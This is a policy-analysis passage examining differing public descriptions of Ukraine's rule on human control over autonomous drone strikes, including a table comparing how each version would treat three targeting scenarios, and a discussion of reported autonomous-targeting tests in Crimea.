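Ukraine has a rule that seems to forbid the "Terminator mode" test, but public descriptions of the rule differ. SOFX reports that regulations prohibit fully autonomous lethal action in the final stage of an engagement and require human verification before any strike. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI during the final stage of target interception. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. Niles reports that Ukrainian officials said at a news conference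 that humans make the final decision.

None of the four quotes the rule or names the law or military order that contains it. Read literally, their descriptions of the rule would permit different things.

| Version of the rule | Pilot marks a tank, drone homes in | Drone searches a box for unknown tanks | Drone searches a box for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human verification before any strike | Allowed | Forbidden, unless checking the box counts | Forbidden, unless checking the box counts |
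| No AI in the final stage | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans | Allowed | Allowed, if a crewed tank does not count as a human target | Forbidden |
| Humans have the final call | Allowed | Depends on whether launching is the final call | Depends on whether launching is the final call |

The description of the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage can't be accurate, because such a ban would outlaw the terminal homing that Ukrainian pilots openly use. The description is probably a loose summary of a rule about choosing targets.

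An official who wanted to permit a launch against an unknown target could most easily use the phrase "the final call", by treating the launch itself as that call. But this reading rules out as little as the Pentagon official's claim about a human "in the loop", and the ten quadcopters also satisfied it.

The official would find it harder to argue that drawing a box satisfies "human verification before any strike". Verifying a target means checking that a particular thing is what you take it to be, and an operator who knows of no vehicle has nothing to check. The official could reply that the operator verified the box by watching the area long enough to be confident that only enemy armour would enter it. That would be a reasonable argument for a closely watched valley, but it moves the check to the start of the operation, whereas the prohibition, as SOFX reports it, concerns the final stage.

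A scout's report wouldn't make the launch count as a human selecting the target either, because the drone may hit a different tank from the one the scout verified 20 minutes earlier.

The middle-strike drones are the more pressing test, because the ministry is scaling up those operations. If the software picks a lorry inside the target grid and nobody confirms it, the ministry's description is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires human verification. Perhaps an operator does confirm the target and the ministry left that step out. Or officials may count designating a grid as the human decision, which would mean accepting that drawing the box selects the target, at least for these drones.

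There may also be an exception for tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine's forces are testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza, which adds that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. This is stronger evidence of official practice than Kokhanovskyy's story, though it contains far less detail: Meduza's summary doesn't mention how large an area the drones search or what they look for. It is compatible with the position that Ukraine does not *field* such weapons, if testing them in combat is not fielding them. A soldier or civilian whom a drone kills in a test is just as dead, however, so a rule with that exception would protect people only until the army decided to experiment. (It is also unclear whether the rule already existed when the "Terminator mode" test took place, so the test may have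 broken no regulation.)

Ukraine has its own reason to keep the rule strict because, as Smith points out, mistakes that kill civilians in this war mostly kill Ukrainians. But Russia has more soldiers and jams drone signals heavily, which makes unsupervised search tempting for Ukraine.

Without the text of the rule, the best clue to what it forbids is how people who work under it behave. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the London event described talks between government decision-makers and defence companies about loosening the rules, and Kokhanovskyy complains about a restriction he wants removed. If drawing a search box already counted as the human decision, the companies would have little reason to seek looser rules.
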